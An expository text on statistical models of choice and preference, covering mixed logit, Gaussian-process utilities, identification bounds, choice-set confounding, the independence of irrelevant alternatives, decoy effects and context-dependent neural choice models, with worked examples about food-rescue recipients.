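Economists use the term mixed logit for a model in which choices follow the logistic formula but the weights vary randomly between people. Kim and colleagues' model has this form. To predict the choice of a random member of the population, the model averages over the possible weights:

P(x above y) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x − y))).

When the weights are normally distributed, this average has no simple formula, so researchers usually draw many values of β and average the resulting probabilities. For three or more options, they average the Plackett-Luce probabilities in the same way.

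Mixed logit makes a more plausible assumption about new options than a model with a single set of weights, because it allows utilities for similar options to be correlated across the population. A person who cares little about distance will like both c and any other needy, distant recipient. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the covariance between the typical utilities of x and y is xᵀΣy, which the model can compute even when both feature vectors are absent from the training data.

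If the three voters in the food example are the whole population and each has Gumbel noise, a loses 33% of its chance of coming first when d is added, and c loses 28%. Under the single set of weights, both lost 38%. c loses less than a because voter 1, who supplies most of c's support, prefers c to d. The difference is small because each voter's noise is large and independent across options.

### Utilities that need not be linear

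Mixed logit still gives each person a linear utility, so nobody in the model can have the middling recipient as a favourite. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replace the linear formula with the assumption that similar options have similar utilities. Before seeing any comparisons, their model gives the utilities of any finite list of options a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance depends on the distance between feature vectors:

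K(x, y) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and y),

where κ controls how quickly the similarity fades. With κ = 1, the utility of d has a correlation of 0.88 with that of a, 0.54 with that of b and 0.03 with that of c. Evidence that a voter likes a therefore raises the prediction for d a good deal and tells us almost nothing about c.

This model has two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise in the answers, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller process, and further comparisons do not reduce it. The other is uncertainty about the utility function f, which shrinks around options that the voter has compared. For two new options r and s, with predicted utilities m(r) and m(s), the model combines them:

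P(r above s) = Φ((m(r) − m(s)) / √(2σ² + v)),

where σ² is the noise variance of each utility and v is the remaining variance of f(r) − f(s). When r and s are unlike anything in the data, v is large and the probability moves towards one half. Fitting remains a convex problem, which makes it as free of false optima as in the linear case.

The two approaches can disagree about the same new recipient. Measured from their average, the utilities of a, b and c in the table are 0.26, −0.04 and −0.21. With these values treated as known and κ = 1, the Gaussian process predicts 0.20 for d, slightly below a, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The linear model puts d 0.38 above a. It applies the same penalty for distance everywhere, while the Gaussian process has no rule that nearer is better and gives d a utility between those of its neighbours a and b. For the remote recipient at (6, 10), the linear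 model predicts a utility 2.38 below the average, far worse than any of the others. The Gaussian process predicts the average with a standard deviation of 1, as it would with no data.

Which answer is better depends on the true preferences. If everyone does dislike distance, the linear model benefits from assuming so, and the Gaussian process lacks that advantage. But the Gaussian process can represent a preference for a middle distance, and its predictions are less confident far from the data. These differences depend on the choice of K, since setting K(x, y) to x·y turns the model back into a linear one with normally distributed weights.

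Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five datasets of measurements, treating the item with the higher value as the preferred one. After training on 100 to 1,000 pairs, the model misordered 12% to 18% of 20,000 test pairs. It was significantly better than a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on three of the datasets. Giving each feature its own κ, so that the model can learn which features matter, cut the error on Boston house prices from 12.9% to 10.4% but didn't help on the others. These tests are weaker evidence about new options than they seem, because random training pairs from a small dataset soon include most of its items. The Boston data cover only 506 districts, so 700 training pairs would normally include nearly all of them.

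Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops the single utility function so it can model circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers cases where people have several conflicting utilities or cannot notice small differences between options.

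Text and images have no obvious list of features such as need and distance. A neural network can learn to convert each option into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer can compute the utility as a weighted sum of those numbers. Most reward models for language models work this way. If the embedding stays fixed, this is the linear model again, and the likelihood is still concave in the final weights. If training also changes the embedding, the likelihood is no longer concave, and two training runs can end with different predictions for new options even when they fit the recorded comparisons equally well.

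A learned embedding replaces the designer's judgment about which options are alike. A new response gets a score close to those of responses with similar embeddings, even if people wouldn't consider the responses similar. For options that people can describe in words, a neural network's advantage over a model with hand-picked features may come largely from features the designer left out. On the Moral Machine data, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) found that an interpretable choice model with added features predicted about as accurately as a neural network.

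## What the collected answers determine about a new option

Suppose the voters in the food example have compared only a with b. Recipient a has one more unit of need than b and is one unit farther away, so under the linear formula their utilities differ by the weight on need plus the weight on distance. Even a million answers would reveal only this sum, not the individual weights.

The average weights used earlier, (1.067, −0.767), and the weights of someone who ignores distance, (0.3, 0), each add up to 0.3. They fit the answers equally well, but one set ranks the new recipient c = (3, 3) above a and the other ranks it below a. The table gives the Plackett-Luce predictions.

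| Weights | a above b | c above a |
|---|---|---|
| (1.067, −0.767) | 57% | 39% |
| (0.3, 0) | 57% | 57% |

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. The preference between c and a is not identified, but preferences about some other new recipients are. A recipient at (4, 3) has two more units of need than a and is two units farther away, so the gap is 0.6 under either set of weights, and both predict that voters choose this recipient over a 65% of the time. In a linear model, a preference between two options is identified when their feature difference is a weighted sum of differences that voters have already judged. A new option's closeness to the data is a poor guide to whether such a preference is identified, since (4, 3) is farther from both a and b than c is.

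A fitting program will return an answer for c anyway. With a slight penalty on large weights, it returns roughly (0.15, 0.15), the shortest weight vector whose entries sum to 0.3. This model predicts that people prefer longer drives, although no voter has expressed that preference. Assuming that nobody likes distance would rule this out and cap the probability of c above a at 57%, but would set no useful lower limit. Together with the old answers, comparisons of b with c would identify both weights.

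### Directions the data cover thinly

Real data usually cover every direction to some extent, but unevenly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a linear Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. Let e be the estimated weight vector minus the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

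√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the recorded comparisons, where z is the difference between the two feature vectors. This makes eᵀΣe the average squared error in the predicted utility gaps of pairs that voters have already judged. The other symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features, so the first term under the root shrinks as answers accumulate and grows with the number of weights to estimate.
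- B is the greatest length the weight vector may have, and L is the greatest length of a feature vector.
- γ equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. When utilities can be large, many answers are nearly certain in advance and reveal little about the size of the gap.
- λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses, and I is the identity matrix. They keep the calculation possible when the data miss a direction entirely.
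- C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open, so the bound describes how the error scales and gives no actual margin of error.

For a new pair with feature difference z, we multiply the right-hand side by √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z). This factor is small if voters have judged many differences that point in the same direction as z. The table gives its value, with λ close to zero, for two ways of dividing the questions between the pairs (a, b) and (b, c).

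| Pair to predict | Feature difference | 90% a–b, 10% b–c | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0.5) and a | (0, −0.5) | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| c and a | (1, 2) | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| (6, 10) and a | (4, 9) | 17.0 | 11.0 |

Under the lopsided division, the factor for the remote recipient at (6, 10) is 16 times the factor for a and b. Errors shrink with the square root of n, so matching the guarantee for a and b would take about 260 times as many answers. Dividing the questions evenly makes the familiar prediction slightly worse and all the others better.

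If voters have compared only a and b, the factor for c and a grows without limit as λ shrinks. Multiplying this factor by the λB² term gives an error bound of at least 0.7 × C × B, however many answers voters give. Only the assumption that the weights are not too large limits the error for c and a.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the bound that a researcher who can choose the next question should ask about the pair with the largest factor. Among a, b and c under the lopsided division, that pair is a and c, which nobody has compared yet.

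Picking the option with the highest estimated utility favours options whose utility the model overestimates, which are often those with little data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which this rule loses at least 0.1 units of utility on average, however many comparisons there are. They propose scoring each option by the lowest utility compatible with the data, measured relative to a common reference option. In their four-option case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

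Caution of this kind can reject a new option even when its estimated score is higher. The recipient at (2, 0.5) has an estimated lead of 0.38 over a. If the right-hand side of the bound were 0.3, the margin of error would be 0.3 × 1.90 = 0.57, which is larger than the lead, so the cautious rule would send the food to a. Developers similarly penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during training, which keeps its responses close to those that the reward model can score reliably.

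The bound covers only error from having too few answers. It assumes that true utility is linear in features fixed in advance, which for a language model would mean freezing every layer of the reward model except the last. If that assumption fails, the prediction for (6, 10) could be wrong by any amount.

### Bounds without a formula for utility

Suppose we drop the linear formula and assume only that each voter has some ranking. As in the food example, two thirds of the voters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. What share would choose a if all three were available?

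There are six unknowns, the shares of voters holding each ranking. They are non-negative and add up to one, and each known pairwise share gives one more linear equation. The share we want is also a sum of unknowns, those for "a, b, c" and "a, c, b". Finding its smallest and largest possible values is therefore a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The two extreme solutions are:

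| Ranking | Fewest voters choose a | Most voters choose a |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b, a, c | 1/3 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1/3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1/3 |

Both populations would give identical answers to every pairwise question, but a third of the first population would choose a, compared with two thirds of the second. Mixing them in different proportions produces every share in between, so pairwise data alone can't narrow the range.

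Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, develop this method to predict what consumers will buy at new prices, and show that it also works for finite option sets. They credit the finite case to Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*. Retailers can use the same idea to plan for the worst case when they offer a new assortment of products. *A Nonparametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (2009) computes the lowest expected revenue among all distributions over rankings that match past sales.

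These bounds tell us nothing about an option that has never been offered. Voters could rank a fourth recipient anywhere, so the share choosing it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The options' features can narrow this range even when we know nothing about how tastes vary between people. For example, in one of his two applications, Manski assumes that each person's utility is linear in the features but leaves the distribution of weights unrestricted.

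The collected answers imply that at least a third of the voters would choose the new recipient at (2, 0.5) over a, although nobody has compared the two. Only a third prefer b to a and only a third prefer c to a, so at least a third prefer a to both. With linear utility, these voters must also prefer a to every point on the line between b and c, including (2, 1.5), which has the same need as a and is half a unit farther away. They therefore dislike distance, and must prefer the new recipient, which has the same need as a and is closer. The share could still be as high as 100%, as it is among the three voters in the food example.

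Kim and colleagues' mixed logit model gives a single probability for every new pair only because it assumes that the weights are normally distributed. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The distribution of weights can then take infinitely many forms, and usually many of them fit the finite number of observed choice probabilities.

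Their linear program searches over distributions of weights. Let tₗ(β) be the probability that a person with weights β makes the l-th observed choice, let bₗ be the share of the population that made it, and let g(β) be the probability that the person makes the choice we want to predict. The upper limit is the largest average of g over all distributions for which the average of each tₗ equals bₗ.

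Every such program has a dual, a second program that approaches the same limit from the other side. Here it looks for numbers λₗ and ν such that

λ₁t₁(β) + λ₂t₂(β) + … + ν ≥ g(β) for every β.

If the inequality holds for every possible person, it also holds on average, so λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + ν is an upper limit on the share we want. Solving the dual gives the lowest such limit. For instance, in the three-recipient example, anyone who chooses a from all three also prefers a to b, so the share can't exceed two thirds. If g equals such a combination of the tₗ, the interval shrinks to a point and the data identify the prediction.

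Scheid and colleagues also prove that populations with r + 2 types of people are enough to find the limits, where r is the number of independent constraints from the data. The search must allow each type to take any weights, because a fixed grid can miss the extremes and give an interval that is too narrow. Observed shares come from samples, so the limits are also uncertain. The paper gives conditions under which their estimates are approximately normal in large samples.

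Computation is the main obstacle when the model has no features, because n options have n! rankings. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) study the closely related problem of testing whether any distribution over rankings fits the data in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. They treat the choice probabilities for unobserved option sets as extra unknowns, which gives n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ variables. For 25 options, that is about 420 million variables instead of 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings. Their software cut the time for one test on a 25-option dataset from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

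Sometimes no distribution fits, so there is nothing to bound. Chang and colleagues found this for choices made by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. One alternative is the model in *A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2022), which can represent some patterns that random utility cannot, although random utility can also represent some that it cannot. A linear program of manageable size can check whether this model fits, and its prediction intervals for new assortments narrow as data on more assortments arrive.

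### When people see options that suit them

All these bounds treat the people who faced one option set as having the same tastes as those who faced another. This is often false, because shops and recommender systems show people what they are likely to want. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) uses the example of people choosing a pet to illustrate the problem.

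Suppose a quarter of a population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Cat people are offered only a cat and a dog 75% of the time, and a cat, a dog and a fish otherwise. Dog people are offered only the cat and the dog 25% of the time, and all three otherwise. Nobody ever chooses the fish, and offering it doesn't change anyone's preferences.

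| Options | Share choosing the dog in the data | Share if everyone saw these options |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 7/10 | 5/8 |

In the data, 90% of the people who see a fish are dog people, compared with half of those who don't, so dogs seem more popular when a fish is available. A model that lets the fish affect the appeal of the dog would predict new data collected in the same way very well, but it would be wrong about what happens if a shop starts showing fish to everyone.

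Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people who each follow a simple logit model can produce any pattern of choice probabilities if their option sets depend on who they are. The proof uses a separate type of person for each option set, who sees only that set and has utilities chosen to match the pattern. Choice data therefore can't distinguish this confounding from real effects of the option set on preferences without information about the people or how they came to see their options.

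In simulations with 20 items, Tomlinson and colleagues varied how strongly people's tastes influenced the options they saw. As this influence grew, models that ignored differences between people became better at predicting held-out choices from the same process, but worse at predicting choices from randomly assigned sets. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data can therefore be a misleading guide to how well a model predicts choices when the options are selected differently.

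The real-world evidence comes from two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. If the two groups had the same tastes, this would violate regularity, the property of random utility models that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. Researchers had used these surveys to demonstrate context effects, in which the other options on offer change a person's preferences.

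Tomlinson and colleagues argue that confounding is the more likely explanation. The data's compilers had inferred each person's options from survey answers, for example counting driving as an option only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Adding context effects to a simple logit model improved the fit significantly in both surveys. Once the model included the travellers' personal characteristics, the improvement was no longer significant, with p-values of 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping. The commuting p-value is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that some real context effect on commuting remains possible.

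There are several ways to correct for confounding:

- Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to choices from sets that the person was unlikely to see. In the pet example, a cat person's choice from all three animals gets three times the weight of the same person's choice from two, and both shares in the data become 5/8. The method requires knowing everything that influenced the option sets, and everyone must have had some chance of seeing each set.
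- Regression puts the person's characteristics into the utility function. This requires characteristics that fully account for differences in taste, which are usually harder to obtain.
- A doubly robust method combines the two and works if either set of assumptions holds, at the cost of noisier estimates.
- Clustering groups people by the options they saw and fits a separate model to each group. It needs no personal data but only gives predictions for people already in the dataset.

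On hotel bookings from Expedia, weighting greatly reduced the estimated dislike of high prices, probably because the site already shows people hotels that suit them, so they choose among those hotels by price. There were no bookings from randomly chosen hotels to check this against. Context effects in these data remained significant after controlling for personal characteristics such as the number of children in a party, but such characteristics can't capture most of what people want from a hotel.

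*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) avoids assumptions about how people came to see their options and derives bounds instead. The method also requires data on how often each option set occurred. In the pet example, 3/8 of people saw two animals, and half of them chose the dog. The other 5/8 saw all three, and 7/10 of them chose the dog. Everyone who chose the dog prefers it to the cat, and everyone who chose the cat prefers it to the dog. The share of the whole population that would choose a dog over a cat is therefore 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 7/10 = 5/8, which is the correct value. The share that would choose the dog from all three animals can only be bounded between 7/16 and 5/8, because people who chose the dog without seeing a fish might have preferred the fish.

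These intervals are narrow because each person in the example reveals a preference between cat and dog. When option sets overlap less, the answers constrain one another less and the intervals widen. Wang shows that data from several markets with different tastes can narrow the intervals to single values, if every market uses the same rule for assigning options and that rule depends only on what each person is predicted to choose.

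Random assignment prevents the problem. Lee and colleagues' participants compared randomly generated recipients, so their views did not affect which pairs they saw. But when chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, their interests determine which answers they compare.

### From sampled issues and people to a population

With random sampling, statistical learning theory can also guarantee how well a collective model will do on questions that nobody in the sample answered. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the case where there are too many people to consult and too many issues to ask about. Each observation is one randomly drawn person's preference on one randomly drawn issue. A procedure uses these observations to choose from a fixed set of candidates, each of which specifies a collective position on every issue. A candidate could be a package of laws or, in the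 food example, a pair of weights that settles every comparison.

For issues with two possible answers, a candidate's score is the probability that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of observations is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

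where c is an unspecified constant and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of candidates. This is the largest number of issues on which the candidates, taken together, can give every possible combination of answers. Linear formulas with two weights have a VC dimension of 2. No such formula can put a above b, b above c and c above a, for instance, so those three questions already rule out some combinations.

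The candidate that agrees with the most sampled answers is then within 2ε of the best candidate for the population. One ε allows for the winner's score being too high in the sample, and the other for the best candidate's score being too low. The required sample size depends on V and not on the number of issues, so a few weights learned from a modest sample can predict the answers to an unlimited number of new comparisons. If every issue could be answered independently of the others, V would equal the number of issues, and answers on some issues would guarantee nothing about the rest.

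This guarantee is an average over issues drawn the same way as the sample. If remote recipients such as (6, 10) make up 5% of future decisions, a model could get all of them wrong and lose only five percentage points of accuracy. The factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound would show that those predictions are unreliable, provided the linear formula holds. The best available candidate may also be poor, in which case coming within 2ε of it is of little use.

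When issues have three or more possible outcomes, Qiu replaces agreement with a score for how closely a candidate's ranking matches each person's. For N outcomes and no known connection between issues, the sufficient sample size grows in proportion to the number of issues times N log N. Qiu also proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for this setting. If every combination of rankings is allowed, no procedure, however large its sample, can reliably respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of outcomes using only people's preferences between those two, and reach a settled answer whenever the population is not evenly split.

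## When a preference depends on what else is offered

Suppose a clerk at the food rescue enters recipient a in the database twice, under two names. The recipient's chance of getting the food should stay the same, because there is still only one recipient and nobody's preferences have changed. The Plackett-Luce process predicts a higher chance because it treats the two entries as separate options.

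| Recipient | Weight | First place before | First place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.92 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Copy of a | 3.92 | – | 0.30 |
| b | 2.91 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| c | 2.46 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The two entries for a together come first 59% of the time, up from 42%, while b falls from 31% to 22%. Ten entries for a would together come first 88% of the time.

The cause is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds of x against y do not depend on what else is offered. The Plackett-Luce process has this property because the total weight of a set A cancels from the odds:

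P(x, A)/P(y, A) = w(x)/w(y) = e^(μ(x) − μ(y)).

No other member of A appears on the right, so adding the copy must leave the odds of a against b at 3.92 to 2.91 and the odds of b against c at 2.91 to 2.46. The probabilities of a, b and c must therefore all fall by the same proportion, 30%.

Transport economists illustrate the problem with buses. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company adds an identical blue bus, independence predicts that each option gets a third, but one would expect half to keep driving. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) traces objections to independence back at least to Gerard Debreu's review of the book in which Luce proposed the axiom.

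Switching to normal noise doesn't help. The Thurstone-Mosteller process violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it still draws noise separately for each copy of an option, and the higher of two draws tends to beat a single one. If all three ways of travelling are equally attractive, independent noise from any one distribution gives each a one-third chance of being chosen.

### Giving similar options similar noise

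The noise in a random utility model stands for everything that affects a choice but isn't among the features, such as a volunteer's fondness for a particular neighbourhood. These influences are the same for two entries for the same building, so the entries should share one noise draw. Both entries then have the same utility, so listing the building twice leaves the shares of a, b and c at 0.42, 0.31 and 0.26.

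Options that are similar but not identical need partly correlated utilities. The nested logit model sorts options into groups, called nests, and correlates the utilities within each nest. If a and its copy form a nest, their joint weight is 2^λ × 3.92, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the correlation is 1 − λ². When λ = 1, the draws are independent and the joint share is 0.59. The share falls to 0.51 when λ = 0.5 and returns to 0.42 as λ approaches 0.

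Someone has to assign each new option to a nest, unless the correlation is computed from features. For example, Chu and Ghahramani's similarity formula gives a correlation of 0.88 between a and the new recipient d = (2, 0.5). If we use this as the correlation between their normal noise terms, most of the noise cancels when voters compare the two, and the probability that d ranks above a rises from 65% to 87%. The higher figure seems more realistic, since d is as needy as a and also closer.

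These models remain consistent, because the correlation between two utilities doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Mixtures of different people also produce correlated utilities, but they only partly solve the duplicate problem. If the three voters in the food example had fixed rankings, adding a copy of a would not change the shares, because voter 2 would choose a or its copy and the others would still choose b and c. A mixed logit model also adds independent Gumbel noise to each voter's utilities. With noise of scale 1, the copy raises the combined share of a and its copy from 0.32 to 0.48, almost as large a jump as before. With noise of scale 0.1, the share rises only from 0.29 to 0.31. How well a mixture handles duplicates therefore depends on how much of the variation in choices comes from stable differences between people. Near-duplicates are common among chatbot responses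 and can also distort the training of a reward model.

### Decoys

Correlated utilities can explain why a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, but they cannot explain why it would make a similar option more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) reported such an effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, using decoys, which are clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. In the food example, a decoy for a could be a recipient at (1.5, 1.2), which is less needy than a and farther away, but needier than b.

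*Deviations of rational choice* describes a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen.

| Option | Without the plain pen | With the plain pen |
|---|---|---|
| Six dollars | 64% | 52% |
| Nice pen | 36% | 46% |
| Plain pen | – | 2% |

Hardly anyone chose the plain pen, but adding it raised the nice pen's share from 36% to 46%. Under independence, that share would have fallen to about 35%. Under regularity, which every random utility model satisfies, it could not have risen above 36%. The experimenters decided who saw the plain pen, so confounding is an unlikely explanation.

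Many studies never offer A and B alone. They offer the pair with a decoy for A, then with a decoy for B. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* explains that this design can still test regularity. If regularity holds, A's share when offered with its decoy is at most its share in the pair alone, and the same is true of B. The shares in the pair alone add up to 100%, so the shares of A and B with their own decoys can't add up to more than that. A smaller effect, in which the odds shift towards the option the decoy favours but these two shares add up to no more than 100%, violates independence but not necessarily random utility.

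Researchers have reported decoy effects in children, honeybees and slime moulds, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52% of the time on average, against 50% by chance, with individual rates from 38% to 68%. Only seven people differed significantly from chance, and two of them favoured the competitor. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* notes doubts about how robust the effect is in consumer choices, and a carefully designed test with films found no effect.

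Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) argue in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that some failures to find the effect occur because the intended decoy is not a decoy by the measure people use to choose. Suppose people have to pick the largest of three rectangles. The target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is as wide as the target but shorter, and it is wider than the competitor. But its area is 40 and the other two each have an area of 50, so someone who judges by area finds it equally inferior to both.

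In the experiments, star shapes produced the effect when people found the decoy much easier to reject against the target. Rectangles with a weaker asymmetry did not produce it when arranged in a triangle. A list of features may therefore not be enough to identify a decoy, because how people combine the features when they compare options also matters.

### Scores that depend on the whole set

A model can represent decoys if an option's utility depends on the set A as well as on the option. The universal logit model, proposed by McFadden, does this by replacing μ(x) with u(x, A):

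P(x, A) = e^(u(x, A)) / Σ e^(u(y, A)), where the sum runs over every y in A.

A utility u(x, A) that depends on the set A as well as the option x can fit any choice probabilities exactly, since u(x, A) can be the logarithm of the share of people who chose x from A. But because u can be chosen separately for each set, it predicts nothing about a set nobody has seen unless we restrict how u changes from one set to another.

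*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a way of splitting u into effects of different orders. Each option has a base utility. Every other option in the set adds a first-order effect to it, every pair of other options adds a second-order effect, and so on. In the pen experiment, adding the plain pen raised the log odds of the nice pen against the money from −0.58 to −0.12, so the plain pen had a first-order effect of 0.45 on the difference between their utilities. We can't tell from the choices whether the plain pen made the nice pen more attractive or the money less attractive. *Deviations of rational choice* likewise gives two explanations, a positive association between the pens or a negative association between the plain pen and the money.

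A second-order effect can represent the compromise effect, in which an intermediate option becomes more attractive when extreme options are offered on both sides of it.

To predict choices involving new options, the model must compute these effects from features. One of the simplest models, the linear context logit, shifts the weight on each feature in proportion to the average features of the set. For example, distance could matter less when every recipient is far away. Tomlinson and colleagues use it as a basic model of context effects. The linear context logit requires six parameters instead of two when there are two features, and would require 552 for the 23 features of the Moral Machine model.

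*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* uses neural networks, which can represent more complicated effects. Its first method, first evaluate then aggregate (FETA), scores an option against each of the others and averages the results:

U(x, A) = U₀(x) + (1/(n − 1)) Σ U₁(x, y),

where n is the size of A and the sum runs over the other options. U₁(x, y) measures how much the presence of y helps x. It needn't mean that x is preferred to y, so both options can help each other. Suppose p gets 0.7 from q, 0.5 from r and 0.1 from s, while q gets 0.2 from p, 0.8 from r and 0.9 from s. With U₀ equal to zero, p beats q by 0.60 to 0.50 when r is the third option, but loses by 0.40 to 0.55 when s is.

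The second method, first aggregate then evaluate (FATE), converts each option y into a list of numbers φ(y), averages these lists over the set, and gives a network the average together with the features of x. FATE can represent interactions among more than two options. It also needs fewer calculations for large sets, because their number grows in proportion to n instead of n².

The table gives the share of pairs each method ordered correctly. The first task is to rank five random points by their distance from the most central one. The second is to rank them by how much each adds to the region the set covers. The third is to rank parts of a photograph by their distance from the camera.

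| Task | Best model without context | FETA | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the central point | 68% | 76% | 90% |
| Contribution to the region | 68% | 80% | 92% |
| Depth in photographs | 80.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% |

The first two tasks guarantee an advantage for models that use context, because the researchers defined the right answer from the whole set. On the photographs, the advantage nearly disappears. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) reports the same pattern for selecting a subset of options. On hotel searches from Expedia, the F1 score, which combines the share of selections that are right with the share of right answers that are selected, was 0.20 for FATE, 0.18 for FETA and 0.16 for the best model without context. On finding the most frequent digit among ten handwritten ones, FATE scored 0.98, and the models without context did no better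 than selecting everything.

### Sets larger than those in training

The Expedia test also required the models to handle new set sizes. Pfannschmidt and colleagues trained them on sets of 10 hotels and tested them on sets of 5 to 38. In a similar test on search results, they trained the models on sets of 5 documents and tested them on sets of 6 to 147. FETA and FATE kept a small lead in both tests.

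Models clearly failed on some artificial tasks. In one, the researchers trained models to find the only digit that occurred once in a set of ten, then tested them on sets of 3 to 20. FETA's accuracy, adjusted for guessing, barely changed. FATE did well on smaller sets, but its accuracy dropped suddenly above ten. This is probably because FATE averages over the set, and an average reflects proportions, not counts. A digit that occurs twice among twenty contributes as much to the average as one that occurs once among ten, so the rule FATE learned for sets of ten no longer works. FETA can instead penalise a digit for each match, whatever the size of the set.

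On another task, choosing the point that adds most to the covered region, both networks became much less accurate when the set size rose from 14 to 15. On the earlier ranking tasks, after training on sets of five and testing on sets of 3 to 24, FETA became more accurate as sets grew, and FATE became only slightly less accurate. A network that accepts sets of any size may therefore still predict poorly for some sizes.

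### Limiting the order of interaction

FETA stops at first-order effects, while FATE mixes all orders together. DeepHalo lets the designer choose the highest order. Each layer of its network averages information about all the options, multiplies the average by a function of one option's own features, and adds the result to that option's representation. One layer gives first-order effects, and each further layer raises the highest possible order by one.

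Limiting the order of effects before training works better than removing higher orders afterwards. On simulated choices with effects up to second order, Zhang and colleagues fitted an ordinary neural network and then deleted everything above second order from its predictions. Its error (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice) was 0.76, compared with 0.09 for DeepHalo with a second-order limit. The ordinary network had spread the simple effects across many orders, so it gave the right answer only when those orders were combined.

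Zhang and colleagues also compared DeepHalo with other models on trips in London and hotel choices on Expedia. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, calculated from the reported results on held-out choices. RUMnet is a neural network that keeps the form of a random utility model.

| Data | Simple logit | RUMnet | FATE | DeepHalo |
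|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips | 42.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| Expedia hotels | 7.2% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

For London, RUMnet, which has no context effects, achieves about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over simple logit. On Expedia it achieves about half. Most of the benefit in London therefore comes from a more flexible utility function, which doesn't require giving up consistency.

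Limiting DeepHalo to second-order interactions hardly affected its fit on the San Francisco shopping trips. Its error was 1.534, compared with 1.533 when all orders were included. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions can capture human choices. This dataset supports that conclusion only weakly, because the model had no information about the travellers, and confounding may have caused much of the apparent context effect.

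### The price of flexibility

If a model's scores depend on the set of options offered, consistency generally no longer holds, so comparisons of a with b give partial information about larger sets only if the model limits how effects vary between sets. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly. With four options, there are 24 ways to rank every subset if there are no context effects, one for each ranking of the four, and 1,990,656 if each subset can have its own ranking. To demonstrate that DeepHalo could recover context effects among four soft drinks, Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 choices from each of the 11 possible sets of two or more drinks.

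Whether a model should account for the other options on offer depends on its purpose. A shop forecasting sales needs a model that accounts for decoys, since they affect what customers buy. A food rescue may prefer a model that ignores them, because a pantry's claim to a donation shouldn't grow when someone adds a worse pantry to the list. A set-dependent model could also let whoever compiles the list influence the result.

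Ideally, one would test independence before deciding, but a fully general test needs an enormous amount of data. Seshadri and Ugander ask how many choices any test would need to distinguish data that satisfy independence from data at least δ away, where δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the worst case, the number grows at least as fast as these expressions, up to a constant:

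| Sets the test covers | Minimum growth in the number of choices |
|---|---|
| All pairs of n options | n/δ² |
| All subsets of n options | √(n2ⁿ)/((log n)^(5/2) δ²) |

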